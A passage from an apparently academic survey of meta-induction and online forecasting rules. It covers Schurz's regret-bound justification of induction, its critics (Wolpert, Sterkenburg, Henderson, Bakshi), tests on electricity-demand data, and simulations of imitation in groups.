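Schurz and Thorn explain the apparent contradiction in the long run by pointing out that the uniform prior gives a total probability of zero to the sequences on which meta-induction does better than a method it dominates. These sequences therefore don't affect the average. Someone who holds this prior considers all infinite sequences equally probable, and so is certain that the outcomes behave like tosses of a fair coin and follow no computable pattern. There are still uncountably many sequences on which meta-induction does better, and Schurz and Thorn argue that a reasonable prior should not exclude them.

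This argument doesn't work for short games, in which every sequence has a positive probability and meta-induction has some regret. Schurz and Thorn therefore ran five methods on all 1,048,576 yes-or-no sequences of 20 rounds. Attractivity weighting and following the leader used a pool of three predictors: majority induction, majority anti-induction and "always 0.5". A method's score is 20 minus its total absolute loss. The last row groups the sequences into ten bands by their share of 1s and gives each band equal weight.

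| | Majority induction | Majority anti-induction | Always 0.5 | Following the leader | Attractivity weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all sequences equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sequences with a score below 8 | 13.7% | 14.9% | 0% | 13.2% | 0% |
| Sequences with a score below 10 | 47.6% | 43.5% | 0% | 44.4% | 60.0% |
| Sequences with a score above 14 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
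| Average score, frequency bands equal | 13.3 | 6.7 | 10 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Attractivity weighting never scores below 8, and it scores above 14 almost as often as majority induction does. Schurz and Thorn conclude that it combines the strengths of induction on regular sequences with the safety of a cautious method on irregular ones. Its lowest score is also much better than its guarantee. With three predictors and 20 rounds, the regret bound is 7.7, which allows scores as low as 2.3.

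But attractivity weighting scores below 10 on 60% of the sequences, a larger share than any other method in the table. Its small losses on most sequences offset its large gains on a few. All five methods average 10, so this trade is neither good nor bad if losses simply add up and every sequence counts equally. To prefer it, the learner must either consider large losses disproportionately harmful or give regular sequences more weight. Weighting the frequency bands equally gives regular sequences more weight, and majority induction then has the highest average.

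### Wolpert's criticism and Schurz's reply

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, argues that the theorem does not depend on a uniform prior. The methods still perform equally well if one averages over all possible priors instead of all sequences. A method that does better than another under some priors does correspondingly worse under the rest. Anyone who recommends a method on the grounds that the real world isn't uniform therefore has to defend a particular non-uniform prior.

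Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, correctly replies that giving all priors equal weight is a uniform prior over priors. In the three-round game, a prior is a list of eight probabilities, one for each possible sequence. Each sequence's probability, averaged over all such lists, is 1/8, and the expected losses depend only on these averages. Schurz's own illustration is weaker because it averages over all possible probabilities of a single event. Doing the same for repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias makes every number of 1s equally probable, and induction has an advantage under that prior.

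Wolpert also compares two ways of choosing a method from a pool. Cross-validation picks the method that did best on data held back for testing, and anti-cross-validation picks the one that did worst. If the pool consists of the majority rule and its opposite, the two always make opposite predictions, so their error rates add up to 1. (Wolpert's text gives the sum as 1/2, but it must be 1 for his argument to work.) On constant sequences, anti-cross-validation is always wrong. By the no-free-lunch theorem, there must be another prior under which anti-cross-validation is right more than half the time, and under that prior cross-validation does worse than guessing. Wolpert concludes that no such way of choosing is guaranteed to succeed whenever some method does.

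Schurz accepts the example but denies that it affects his theorem, because the successful method isn't in the pool. If the learner could see anti-cross-validation's forecasts, its own long-run success would approach that method's wherever that method was the best. Wolpert and Schurz are therefore both right, since Wolpert's claim is about all conceivable methods and Schurz's is only about those accessible to the learner.

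Wolpert also misunderstands Schurz as recommending a prior under which all frequencies of 1s are equally probable, and objects that statistical physics successfully assumes equal probabilities for individual patterns. Schurz answers that he never recommended that prior and that meta-induction doesn't depend on any prior. He adds that the priors in question are degrees of belief before any experience, so findings about physical systems don't bear on them.

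Wolpert and Schurz largely agree on how meta-induction can have an advantage. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, two methods have the same average loss, but their losses can still differ on individual sequences. Wolpert calls such differences "head-to-head" distinctions. In the three-round table, majority anti-induction trails majority induction by 2.0 on two sequences, and majority induction trails it by 1.0 on four, so their largest deficits differ even though their average losses are equal. A regret bound is also a head-to-head result. With two predictors and 1,000 rounds, a learner using exponential weights never trails either predictor by more than 18.6, while one of them may trail the learner by hundreds. Schurz acknowledges that Wolpert's idea comes close to his own answer for the short run.

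Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with Schurz about the prior, which they regard as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. They take the theorem to show that no method that uses only data can be good everywhere. Many standard algorithms require a model from the user as well as data, and we can ask them only to do as well as possible relative to that model. Regret bounds are also relative guarantees, but they are relative to the pool instead of a model.

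Wolpert and Schurz still disagree about whether a head-to-head advantage is a reason to prefer a method. Wolpert holds that under the most conventional versions of Bayesian decision theory it is not, so he rejects the claim that meta-induction solves Hume's problem. Someone who ranks methods by their expected loss under a prior compares only their average losses, not their losses on individual sequences. Schurz's justification is meant to hold for any prior, so he counts a small maximum regret on every sequence as a reason in itself. Wolpert also doubts that the guarantees are very relevant to actual science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

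## Checking the rules on real forecasts

A regret bound limits the learner's loss on every sequence, but worst-case sequences are rare in practice, so a learner also needs to know how well the rules do on ordinary data. Tests measure the loss on one or a few recorded sequences. They also allow a comparison with the plain average of the pool's forecasts, which requires no track records.

### Attractivity weighting against "take the best"

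Psychologists have proposed "take the best" as a model of how people decide with little information. To judge which of two cities is larger, someone using this rule checks cues such as "has a university", starting with the one that has been right most often, and goes by the first that favours either city. If each cue is treated as a predictor that abstains when it favours neither city, the rule is a form of following the leader.

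*Attractivity Weighting* (Thorn and Schurz 2016) compared this rule with attractivity weighting on 20 data sets, including ones on city populations, house prices, fuel consumption and the sleep of mammals. Thorn and Schurz ran 1,000 games on each data set. Each game went through every pair of objects in random order, so a game with 50 objects would have 1,225 rounds. Both rules could also use the opposite of any cue, and attractivity weighting averaged only the cues that distinguished between the two objects.

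Take-the-best usually scored slightly higher, but its average lead exceeded 0.01 at any stage on only four of the 20 data sets. The worst-case guarantee is much weaker. The data sets averaged about seven cues, or about 14 predictors when each cue's opposite is included, and for that many predictors the bound allows attractivity weighting to trail the best cue by up to 0.12 per round after 1,000 rounds.

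The two rules made the same forecast 98% of the time. Because the pairs came in random order, each cue's success rate settled quickly, and following the leader does well when one predictor keeps its lead. The test shows that attractivity weighting loses little accuracy on such data, but it doesn't test the protection that the rule offers, because these data contain nothing the learner needs protection from.

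Enlarging the pool of methods made more difference than the choice between these two rules. Linear regression on the cues generally did best. When Thorn and Schurz added regression and two simpler ways of weighting cues to the pool, attractivity weighting came close to the best method from the early rounds on. This raised the average number of cues it needed per decision from 2.5 to 7.1.

### Electricity demand in Slovakia and France

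*Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) tests exponential weights and fixed share on day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in Slovakia and France. The Slovakian data cover demand between 11:00 and 12:00 on 1,095 days from 2005 to 2007, with 35 predictors whose methods were unknown. The French data cover 320 days from September 2007 to August 2008 in half-hour steps, for 15,360 rounds. The 24 predictors were variants of three statistical methods, and the learner had to forecast the next 24 hours at noon each day.

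Many of these predictors sometimes abstained, for instance because they were designed for winter. In each round, the learner divided the weight among the predictors that issued a forecast. Its regret against each predictor covers only the rounds in which that predictor issued one.

The loss was squared error. The table gives the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average loss. Median demand was 703 megawatts in Slovakia and 56.3 gigawatts in France.

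| | Slovakia, best settings in hindsight (MW) | Slovakia, settings chosen during play (MW) | France, best settings in hindsight (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31.1 | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single predictor | 30.4 | – | 0.782 |
| Best fixed weighted average | 29.2 | – | 0.683 |
| Exponential weights | 30.5 | 30.7–31.1 | 0.718 |
| Exponential weights, gradient version | 28.2 | 28.2–28.4 | 0.629 |
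| Fixed share | 27.0 | 27.8 | about 5% below the gradient version |

Ordinary exponential weights hardly improved on the plain average. The gradient version reduced the error by about 9% in Slovakia and 13% in France, and fixed share reduced it further. Devaine and colleagues also found that the combined forecasts had large errors less often than the individual predictors did.

The gradient version differs from the ordinary rule in how it scores predictors. Suppose demand is 700, the learner forecasts 710, predictor A forecasts 720 and predictor B forecasts 680. A and B have the same squared loss, 400, so the ordinary rule treats them alike. But the learner's forecast was too high, so more weight on B would have improved it. The gradient version therefore replaces each predictor's loss with

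2 × (learner's forecast − outcome) × (predictor's forecast)

which is 14,400 for A and 13,600 for B. For a convex loss, the learner's regret against any fixed weighted average of the predictors is at most its regret in these substitute losses. The learner thus competes with the best weighted average instead of the best single predictor. On both data sets it did better than that average, because its weights could change over time.

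Good results depended on learning rates far above the ones that give the best bounds. In Slovakia, the best rate in hindsight was about 50 times the theoretical one for the ordinary rule and about 5,000 times for the gradient version. The theoretical rate allows for errors as large as 1,020 megawatts, the highest demand in the data, while typical errors were about 30 megawatts. At the theoretical rate, the weights stayed nearly equal, so the combined forecast was almost the plain average. Devaine and colleagues report the same problem in a 2009 study of ozone forecasts by Mallet, Stoltz and Mauricette, which gave results only for settings chosen in hindsight.

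To choose the learning rate during play, they ran the rule with many rates in parallel and each day used the rate with the lowest total loss so far. This method, which follows the leader among learning rates, produced the good results in the middle column of the table, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

A bound would have been a weak guarantee here anyway. With 35 predictors and errors up to 1,020 megawatts, the bound of 2 ln K for squared loss becomes 2 × 1,020² × ln 35, which averages about 6,760 per day over 1,095 days. Added to the best predictor's average squared loss of 924, that would have limited the learner's root mean square error only to 88 megawatts, nearly three times what the plain average achieved.

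### Why the plain average is hard to beat

Averaging removes the part of the predictors' errors that they don't share. For squared loss there is an exact formula, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995:

loss of the average forecast = average loss of the predictors − average squared distance of their forecasts from the average forecast

On the fourth day of the rain example, each forecast was 0.3 away from the average forecast, so the average forecast's squared loss was 0.3² = 0.09 lower than the mean loss of the individual forecasts (0.16 instead of 0.25). For a given mean loss, the plain average does better when the forecasts differ more.

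Weighting predictors by their track records improves little on a plain average when the predictors are about equally good. Suppose A and B have independent errors that average zero, with mean squared errors of 1 and 1.5. The plain average then has a mean squared error of 0.625, and the ideal weights, 60% for A and 40% for B, lower it only to 0.60. A learner who overestimates the difference and gives A 80% of the weight gets 0.70, and one who follows A alone gets 1. When one predictor is much worse, the plain average can do worse than the better predictor alone. If B's mean squared error is 4, the plain average's is 1.25, compared with 1 for A alone and 0.80 for the ideal weights.

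On the French data, relying too heavily on the leader increases a learner's error. As the learning rate rises, ordinary exponential weights get closer to simply following the leader, and their error rises to 0.784, well above the plain average's 0.724. The best single predictor has a similar error, 0.782. But this comparison exaggerates the advantage of averaging, because the French predictors were more active in difficult periods and their errors count only when they were active.

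Low regret against the best single predictor therefore doesn't mean the learner has done as well as the plain average. A learner can keep its regret against the plain average low as well by adding that average to the pool as one more predictor, which hardly raises the regret bound. The gradient version doesn't need this, because the weighted averages it is measured against already include the plain average.

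Initial weights matter for the same reason. The French pool contained 15 variants of one method, eight of another and one of a third. When Devaine and colleagues gave each method a third of the initial weight, the error of ordinary exponential weights with the best learning rate fell from 0.718 to 0.684. The gradient version did not benefit, because it can already correct for overlapping predictors.

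Forecasters continue to apply these rules to new quantities, such as the hard-drive failures discussed earlier. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) applies them to temperature.

### When everyone imitates the successful

Averages work because the predictors' errors differ, but people who copy successful forecasters make the same errors as those forecasters. Thorn and Schurz (2012), in *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated how this copying affects a group. In each of 1,000 rounds, 10,000 players made their own forecasts, and imitators could revise theirs after seeing everyone else's. The group's forecast was the majority view for yes-or-no questions and the average for numbers.

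On their own, ordinary players got 47% of yes-or-no questions wrong, or were off by 0.5 on average when predicting a number between 0 and 1. In some runs, 10% of the players were independent forecasters with an error of 0.1.

| Players | Yes-or-no: average player's error | Yes-or-no: group's error | Numbers: average player's error | Numbers: group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.005 |
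| All follow the leader | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| All use attractivity weighting | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 10% good, the rest independent | 0.433 | 0.000 | 0.460 | 0.005 |
| 10% good, the rest follow the leader | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.096 | 0.086 |
| 10% good, the rest use attractivity weighting | 0.079 | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.010 |

When all players were equally good, following the leader destroyed the group's accuracy without helping the individuals. One player got ahead by luck, and everyone else began to copy her. They then shared her errors, so nobody could overtake her, however badly she forecast. Requiring a challenger to be ahead by 0.05 or even 0.25 before players switched did not restore the group's accuracy.

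When players predicted numbers, attractivity weighting preserved most of the group's accuracy, because each player averaged several others' predictions. It also cut the average player's error from 0.5 to 0.015. On yes-or-no questions, the players had to round their weighted averages to yes or no, and this benefit disappeared.

Imitation helped individuals much more when some players really were better than others. It could also help the group if independent players tended to be wrong. When 90% of the players were wrong 55% of the time and the rest were wrong 10% of the time, a group of independent players gave the wrong answer in 86% of rounds. The group erred in 11% of rounds when the weaker players followed the leader, and in 7.5% when they used attractivity weighting.

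Limiting whom players could copy also preserved some of the group's accuracy. When all were equally good and saw only their eight nearest neighbours, players who followed the leader had a group error of 0.058 when forecasting numbers, compared with 0.495 when they saw everyone. Players who averaged their neighbourhood's forecasts did better, with an average individual error of 0.059 and a group error of 0.005, which matched the group error of independent players.

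None of this contradicts the regret bounds, because the pool gets worse when independent forecasters become imitators. Thorn and Schurz therefore recommend adding imitators to a group without replacing its independent forecasters. If someone also publishes the average of the independent forecasts, imitators can copy that too. Keeping forecasts independent in practice means collecting each forecaster's own view before showing anyone the others'.

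### Changes that the data do not contain

Tests on recorded data are good evidence of how a rule will do while conditions stay similar, and they can reveal problems that aren't apparent from the bounds, such as learning rates that are much too low. They can't show how the rule would handle a change that didn't happen during the test. The random order of the paired comparisons ruled out any lasting change in cue quality. Devaine and colleagues left out 46 of the 366 days in the French test year: public holidays and the days around them, clock changes and the winter holidays. Demand departs from its usual pattern on such days, so the results provide little evidence of how the rules would do on them.

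The earlier example of a leader that turns bad shows how misleading a test can be. Predictor A is right for 900 rounds and then wrong for 100, while B is wrong in every tenth round. The settings are unchanged, and the follow-the-leader rule starts with A.

| Rule | Loss in the first 900 rounds | Loss in the last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Following the leader | 0 | 100 |
| Fixed share | 6 | 24 |
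| Exponential weights | 9.5 | 91 |
| Plain average | 45 | 55 |

If a test ended after round 900, following the leader would rank first and the plain average last. In the next 100 rounds, following the leader does worst, and the plain average loses less than exponential weights. The first 900 rounds could equally have come from a sequence in which A stays right, so a learner who chose the rule that tested best would have been wrong in all of the last 100 rounds.

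## Judging whether the guarantee justifies trusting the leading predictor

Every regret bound so far covers the rule that combines the forecasts, and none limits the losses of the predictor now in the lead. Yet people who consult track records usually want to know whether they can trust that predictor. Schurz has the same problem, because his theorem is about meta-induction, while Hume asked about ordinary object-induction. Both cases therefore need an argument that the justification for the combining rule extends to the predictor it favours.

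This second step of the argument has received much less space than the first. Bakshi points out that it takes up less than two of the 372 pages in Schurz's 2019 book. Sterkenburg and Henderson have each reconstructed it in more detail, and together their versions come to this:

1. The combining rule is optimal relative to the pool.
2. If a rule is optimal, we are justified in following its forecasts.
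3. Object-induction has so far been much more successful than its rivals in the pool.
4. The rule therefore gives object-induction nearly all the weight, and the two make nearly the same forecast.
5. If we are justified in following one method's forecast, and a second method makes nearly the same forecast, we are justified in following the second method's forecast too.
6. We are therefore justified in following object-induction's forecast.

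Only the third premise is empirical, and it concerns the past, so Schurz considers the argument free of the circularity Hume found in attempts to justify induction. The same argument would apply to any leading predictor, such as the wind forecaster with the best record.

### Reasons to act and reasons to believe

Reichenbach's patient should have the operation if nothing else could help. But this gives the patient no reason to expect a recovery, and Reichenbach added that it would be better to know that the operation will work. If a rule's optimality likewise provides only a reason to act, a learner may have to act on the rule's forecast without any grounds for believing it.

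Sterkenburg thinks it is a mistake to call such a justification merely pragmatic. A guarantee of success whenever success is possible is weaker than an unconditional one, but he counts it as epistemic, meaning that it bears on truth and not just usefulness, as long as "success" means accuracy. Loss measures accuracy, so optimality qualifies. However, optimality concerns a rule's total loss over many rounds, whereas the learner needs to justify one particular forecast.

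Sterkenburg notes that if long-run optimality were enough, every forecast would be justified, because a rule can forecast anything up to any finite date and still be optimal in the long run. Regret bounds exclude large early losses, but they don't single out one forecast either. On the fourth day of the rain example, attractivity weighting put all its weight on B and forecast 0.3, while exponential weights with the gradually falling learning rate would have forecast 0.56. Both rules have proved regret bounds, but only the second forecast puts the chance of rain above one half. Sterkenburg's solution is to rely on cases in which one predictor is so far ahead that all optimal rules make nearly the same forecast.

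Schurz also distinguishes justifying a method from justifying belief in its forecasts. The best available method may be only slightly better than guessing, in which case a learner can use its yes-or-no forecasts without believing them. For probability forecasts, he proposes an "optimality principle": if someone has to act as if she accepted one of the available sets of probabilities, it is rational for her to adopt the rule's probabilities as her own degrees of belief. Someone deciding how much to bet on rain, for example, has to act on some probability of rain. His reason for the principle is that people's conscious beliefs should agree with the beliefs implicit in their actions.

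This principle hardly applies to Reichenbach's patient. Consenting to the only possible remedy makes sense whether the chance of recovery is 1% or 90%, so consent implies no particular degree of belief. A grid operator who buys backup power in proportion to the probability of a calm day acts on a particular number, and the rule's forecast is sensible to use because it has a guarantee. But the guarantee gives her no reason to expect that about a fifth of the days given a forecast of 0.2 will be calm.

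Schurz restricts the principle to beliefs that affect what people do. Someone can rely on Newton's laws to predict where a planet will be, and accept that prediction, without believing that gravitational forces exist.

### How large a lead the leader needs

A leader can have most of the weight and still disagree with the rule. Suppose the leader has 60% of the weight and nine rivals share the other 40% equally. The leader gives rain a probability of 0.7, and every rival gives it 0.1. The rule's forecast is

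0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46

The leader's forecast puts the chance of rain above one half and the rule's forecast puts it below, even though the leader has 13.5 times the weight of any single rival. If the day stays dry, the leader's absolute loss is 0.7 and the rule's is 0.46. A learner who copies the leader here is using the follow-the-leader strategy, which the regret bound for exponential weights does not cover.

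This is why Sterkenburg requires the third premise to state that object-induction has been much more successful, and not merely the most successful. For exponential weights, we can calculate how much more. If the leader's total loss is lower by *d* than that of each of its K − 1 rivals, its share of the weight is

*w* = 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−η*d*))

and the rule's forecast differs from the leader's by at most 1 − *w*. The table uses ten predictors and the learning rate for 1,000 rounds.

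| Leader's lead over each rival | Leader's weight | Largest possible difference between the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 19 | about 60% | 0.40 |
| 32 | about 90% | 0.10 |
| 50 | about 99% | 0.01 |

A lead of 50 after 1,000 rounds means that the leader's average loss is 0.05 below every rival's. Scientific forecasting may well have such a lead over horoscopes, but Sterkenburg leaves open whether science has been that successful. When the rivals are also competent, the leader often isn't an adequate substitute for the rule. In the tests on Slovakian electricity demand, fixed share had a lower error than the best single predictor, so copying that predictor would not have matched fixed share's accuracy.

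### Agreement by luck

Henderson argues that even close agreement between the forecasts does not justify following object-induction. Suppose one person predicts by careful scientific reasoning, another flips a coin, and the coin happens to give the same answer. The coin-flipper's prediction is not justified, because one function of justification is to exclude luck.

Henderson allows that justification can pass from one method to another if we have good reason to expect them to agree. For example, a simplified method may omit some details of a more thorough one and still get decent results. Justification then passes only from the thorough method to the simplified one. The combining rule succeeds by using object-induction's success, whereas object-induction succeeds, if it does, because of how the world is structured. She concludes that the rule could inherit justification from object-induction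 but cannot confer any on it, even for a single forecast.

Schurz (2023) concedes in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* that the fifth premise is too strong as Henderson formulates it. He replies that his argument needs only a much weaker condition, which he considers highly plausible.

Requiring the learner to know in advance that the forecasts will agree, and why, would exclude the coin. If she has calculated that the leader has 99% of the weight, she knows before seeing either forecast that they will differ by at most 0.01. To learn that the coin agrees, she would have to do the scientific reasoning as well. Under this condition, she has good reason to use the leader's forecast instead of the rule's. This does not answer Henderson's point about direction, since the leader's forecast is acceptable only because it is close to the rule's, and object-induction gains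 no independent justification. The argument may be enough for someone deciding whether to act on a forecast, but it does not justify induction as a method.

### Which method earned the record

The third premise is that object-induction has the best record, but it leaves open which methods count as object-induction. Bakshi calls this the identification problem. Object-induction predicts that the sun will rise and that the next electron will have a mass of 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, but it is little help in predicting stock prices. We can't define it as whatever works in each field, because the premise would then be true by definition and no longer be evidence about induction.

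In 2020, Schurz and Thorn suggested borrowing a criterion from the philosopher John Norton, who holds that there is no universal form of induction and that facts specific to each field determine which inferences are good. Bakshi objects that this criterion can conflict with track records. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. This was a good inference by Norton's criterion because a principle about crystals supported it, but a meta-inductivist would not have favoured her way of predicting because it had not yet proved much more successful than the alternatives.

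Sterkenburg believes the argument doesn't need a definition of scientific method. He treats science as a single predictor that competes with horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues, and notes that most people agree that scientific method exists, even if nobody can describe it exactly. This seems adequate for a comparison with horoscopes, but it doesn't settle which of several scientific methods to use. A learner choosing between particular forecasters avoids this difficulty by assigning weights to the forecasters themselves, whether or not their methods count as inductive.

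She does face what Bakshi calls the indetermination problem, a version of Goodman's puzzle. A predictor G might have forecast a sunrise every day until now, as ordinary induction has, but forecast darkness for tomorrow. G and induction would have the same record and therefore the same weight. If they are the only predictors in the pool, the rule gives a sunrise tomorrow a probability of 0.5. Bakshi concludes that the argument can't justify following induction even for now. At most, it justifies following some method that shares induction's record. A more ordinary case is a wind forecaster who will switch to a worse model tomorrow, but whose record today is the same as it would be without the switch.

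Schurz replies that his claim about induction's superior record concerns methods that people have used, and nobody uses G. In his 2019 book he also favours leaving such predictors out of the pool because they take longer to describe than ordinary induction. Bakshi answers that leaving G out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which assumes that G will not turn out to be right. That assumption is itself inductive, so the justification is circular again.

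The learner could instead give G a small starting weight. If G has 0.1% of the weight and induction has the rest, the rule forecasts tomorrow's sunrise with a probability of 0.999. The regret bound against G over the next 1,000 rounds is then about 102, compared with 18.6 if the weights are equal. The learner can therefore forecast almost exactly as induction does without ruling G out. But a regret bound holds for any positive starting weights, so it cannot justify giving G less. Sterkenburg defends equal weights because they provide the strongest guarantee that is the same for all predictors. Schurz's result about predictors that switch between methods doesn't help either, because it limits how much a learner can lose relative to G over time but doesn't determine what she should forecast for tomorrow.

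The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed solving the puzzle by counting predictors. Among predictors that depart from induction once, each on a different future date, only the one that departs tomorrow disagrees with induction about tomorrow. If the pool contains induction and one such predictor for each of the next 99 days, then 99 of the 100 predictors forecast a sunrise tomorrow. Schurz objects that a predictor may depart from induction more than once. If the pool contains every possible pattern of agreeing and disagreeing with induction over the coming days, half of the predictors forecast darkness tomorrow.

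Shogenji's broader criticism, as Thorn and Psillos (2023) describe it in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, is that Schurz's approach contains two tensions. The first is between the claim that meta-induction justifies ordinary inductive practice and the fact that this practice generally makes no reference to meta-induction. The second is between people's high confidence in inductive conclusions and the modest kind of justification that meta-induction supplies. Shogenji adds that anyone who could answer Goodman's puzzle could defend induction directly and would no longer need meta-induction.

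Schurz answers the first tension by saying that people often do combine sources according to their merits. Patients weigh the opinions of two doctors who disagree, and researchers pool many studies in meta-analyses. To the second, he replies that he denied only that anyone can prove in advance that induction is reliable, so experience could still provide evidence that it is. He can supply such evidence only if his attempt to justify generalisations succeeds, because the regret bound alone does not support a confidence of 0.999 in anything.

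### Disagreement about the past

The third premise also requires that people can agree on the record. J. Brian Pitts, another of Schurz's critics, points out that believers in prophecy often rely on track records too. In the Hebrew Bible, Moses expects the Israelites to conquer Canaan against the military odds because God has already rescued them from Egypt. King Croesus is said to have tested the Greek oracles before trusting the one at Delphi. Someone who accepts these reports will calculate different weights from someone who rejects them, and may be meta-inductively justified in following prophecy.

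Schurz accepts this reasoning but disputes the reports. If the story about Croesus were true, he says, the test would count in the oracles' favour. He requires records of past events to use a shared observational language and to come from several independent observers, and he knows of no miracle report that meets these standards. Thorn and Psillos think Pitts's challenge is legitimate and that Schurz answers it.

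Schurz's standards do not presuppose that miracles are impossible. But he also argues that any new miracle report is probably false because most earlier ones were false. This argument is an induction from past reports, so it can't help establish the track record that is supposed to justify induction.

Disagreements about a few outcomes can greatly change the weights. Suppose there are ten predictors, the learning rate is set for 1,000 rounds, and two people disagree about whether one predictor was right in 30 of those rounds. The weights they give that predictor, relative to the others, will differ by a factor of almost 60.

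### Justification for now

Even if every premise is true, Sterkenburg argues, the conclusion covers only the present forecast. To justify following object-induction from now on, we would have to know that it will stay far ahead of its rivals, and its past success does not establish that. If a rival begins to do better, the rule will shift its weight to the rival. So the argument justifies sticking with science only for now. He still considers this an important result and describes the argument as coming "remarkably close to its grand aim".

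A large lead somewhat extends the justification for following the leader, because the rule will keep most of the weight on the leader for many more rounds. But the rule will do this even if the leader is wrong in every one of those rounds, as in the earlier example of a leader that turns bad. Someone can therefore be justified in following the leader for those rounds and still lose heavily throughout.

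Igor Douven, who used computer simulations to explain why induction has been so successful, took Schurz's results to justify believing that the world is uniform enough for induction to work. Sterkenburg objects in *On Explaining the Success of Induction* (2021) that the results do not justify this assumption. Schurz replied in 2024 by distinguishing two senses in which the justification might hold only "for now". One is that new evidence could overturn it, as it could any scientific theory, and he accepts this. The other is that it covers only the next event, which he regards as a genuine challenge because the learner in the standard prediction game forecasts only the next event.

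His solution is to have the learner play many more games, including ones with forecasts of distant events and with events in different orders. Some of these forecasts can be about past events, such as ice ages, provided that nobody used knowledge of those events to design the methods. This is meant to justify believing that the learner's probabilities are exchangeable, which means, as with the data in conformal prediction, that the order of the cases carries no information. For example, if two out of three observed birds could fly, the probability that the next bird can fly doesn't depend on which of the three could not.

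Schurz sets three conditions for believing that the rule's probabilities are exchangeable:

- They have been at least approximately exchangeable in all the games so far.
- The games have been numerous and varied enough that nobody could have produced or prevented this result by design.
- The pool includes a basic inductive method, such as the straight rule, and for each possible outcome a predictor that always gives it a high probability. The straight rule does well if the chances are constant, and the others can reveal that they are not.

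Under the optimality principle, the learner may then adopt these probabilities as her own beliefs about both the next event and later ones. She can use the same procedure to estimate how often a given method will be right. Experience can thus support the claim that a method is reliable, though nobody can prove it in advance.

One calculation in the paper overstates how quickly the straight rule outweighs a less accurate rival. Schurz considers an event with a constant probability of 0.7 and a rival that forecasts 0.9 in 40% of rounds and copies the straight rule in the rest. With 100 predictors, he calculates that the straight rule will have at least 11,638 times the rival's weight after 1,000 rounds. But his proof uses 0.124 as the rival's expected extra squared loss in each round when it forecasts 0.9, and the correct figure is 0.2², or 0.04. With that figure, the ratio is only about 19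 after 1,000 rounds, and it takes roughly 10,000 rounds to reach the size he reports.

A more serious problem is that all the games played so far concern past events. G has done exactly as well as induction in every one of them, and further games about the past won't separate the two. Schurz expects artificial methods to become too complicated as the tests accumulate, which is true of a method that deviates only on particular untested sequences, because each new test requires another exception. But G needs only a single date, however many tests there are. The learner must already have a reason to disregard G before she can extend her trust beyond the next forecast, and Schurz's argument from simplicity is open to Bakshi's charge of circularity.

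Schurz limits his result to what he calls weak generalisations, such as that ravens will be black for the next 1,000 years. These cover periods over which people can test forecasts. Claims about all future time, such as that salt always dissolves in water, require an inference to the best explanation, and he says meta-induction cannot justify that kind of inference.

### Using the leader after the scorekeeping stops

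Suppose someone picks the leading predictor after 1,000 rounds, then uses only its forecasts and stops tracking the others. Even if the argument was sound when she chose, she no longer follows the combining rule, so its regret bound does not cover her later losses. Schurz proved that, in the long run, attractivity weighting dominates every method that copies a single predictor at a time.

She can still calculate the most she could have missed, because she sees the leader's forecasts and the outcomes. No predictor's loss can be below zero, so none can have beaten the leader by more than the leader's own total loss. If that loss is 5 since she stopped tracking the others, then no other predictor, including any that appeared later, can have beaten the leader by more than 5 over that period.

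She can use the same reasoning to work out how long the leader remains a good substitute for the rule. If the leader was 100 ahead of each of nine rivals when she stopped, and the learning rate stays the same, the rule would still give it about 99% of the weight until it has accumulated another 50 in losses. That takes 1,000 rounds at an average loss of 0.05 per round, or 100 rounds at 0.5.

She can therefore conclude that the leader had the best record among the predictors she tracked and that, as long as its losses stay small, she has missed little by ignoring the rest. This doesn't entitle her to conclude that its next forecast will be good. If its losses start to rise, she can't tell whether events have become harder for everyone to predict or whether one of the predictors she stopped tracking is now getting them right.

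## Handling errors that cannot be undone

Every guarantee discussed so far adds up losses over the whole game, so it assumes that the game continues after a bad round. If its leading predictor starts to fail, the learner can then shift weight to another. But if one error can bankrupt an investor or kill a patient, there may be no later rounds in which to do better.

### How a vanishing average risk leads to ruin

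Suppose someone flies a drone T times and relies on a pool of wind forecasts to decide when and where to fly. A crash destroys the drone. The loss in each round is the probability of a crash, and the learner's exceeds the best predictor's by 1/√T in every round. With 10,000 flights, that is an excess risk of 1% per flight. As T grows, the average excess tends to zero, so the learner meets the standard for optimality. But even if the excess were the only risk, the probability of surviving all 10,000 flights would be

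0.99^10,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴

The excess risks add up to 100, which is within the regret bound of 107 for exponential weights with ten predictors. Longer games make matters worse, although the risk per flight falls:

| Excess risk per round | Survival, T = 100 | Survival, T = 10,000 | Survival, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| 1/T | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1/(T√T) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

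The chance of survival approaches 1 only in the last row, where the total excess risk tends to zero as well as the average.

Treating a crash as a million times worse than an ordinary error doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss and so still allows 107 crashes. Even if the learner knows that one of ten predictors carries no risk at all, the bound falls only to ln 10, or 2.3 expected crashes, so ruin could still be certain.

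### Why learning by trial needs recoverable mistakes

Even if one of ten predictors never errs, the majority vote described earlier can make three mistakes, which is too many if mistakes cannot be undone. If the learner can ask a reliable adviser instead of acting, it can avoid all mistakes by acting only when the predictors that have not yet erred all agree, and asking otherwise. Each answer rules out at least one of these predictors, so the learner asks at most nine times.

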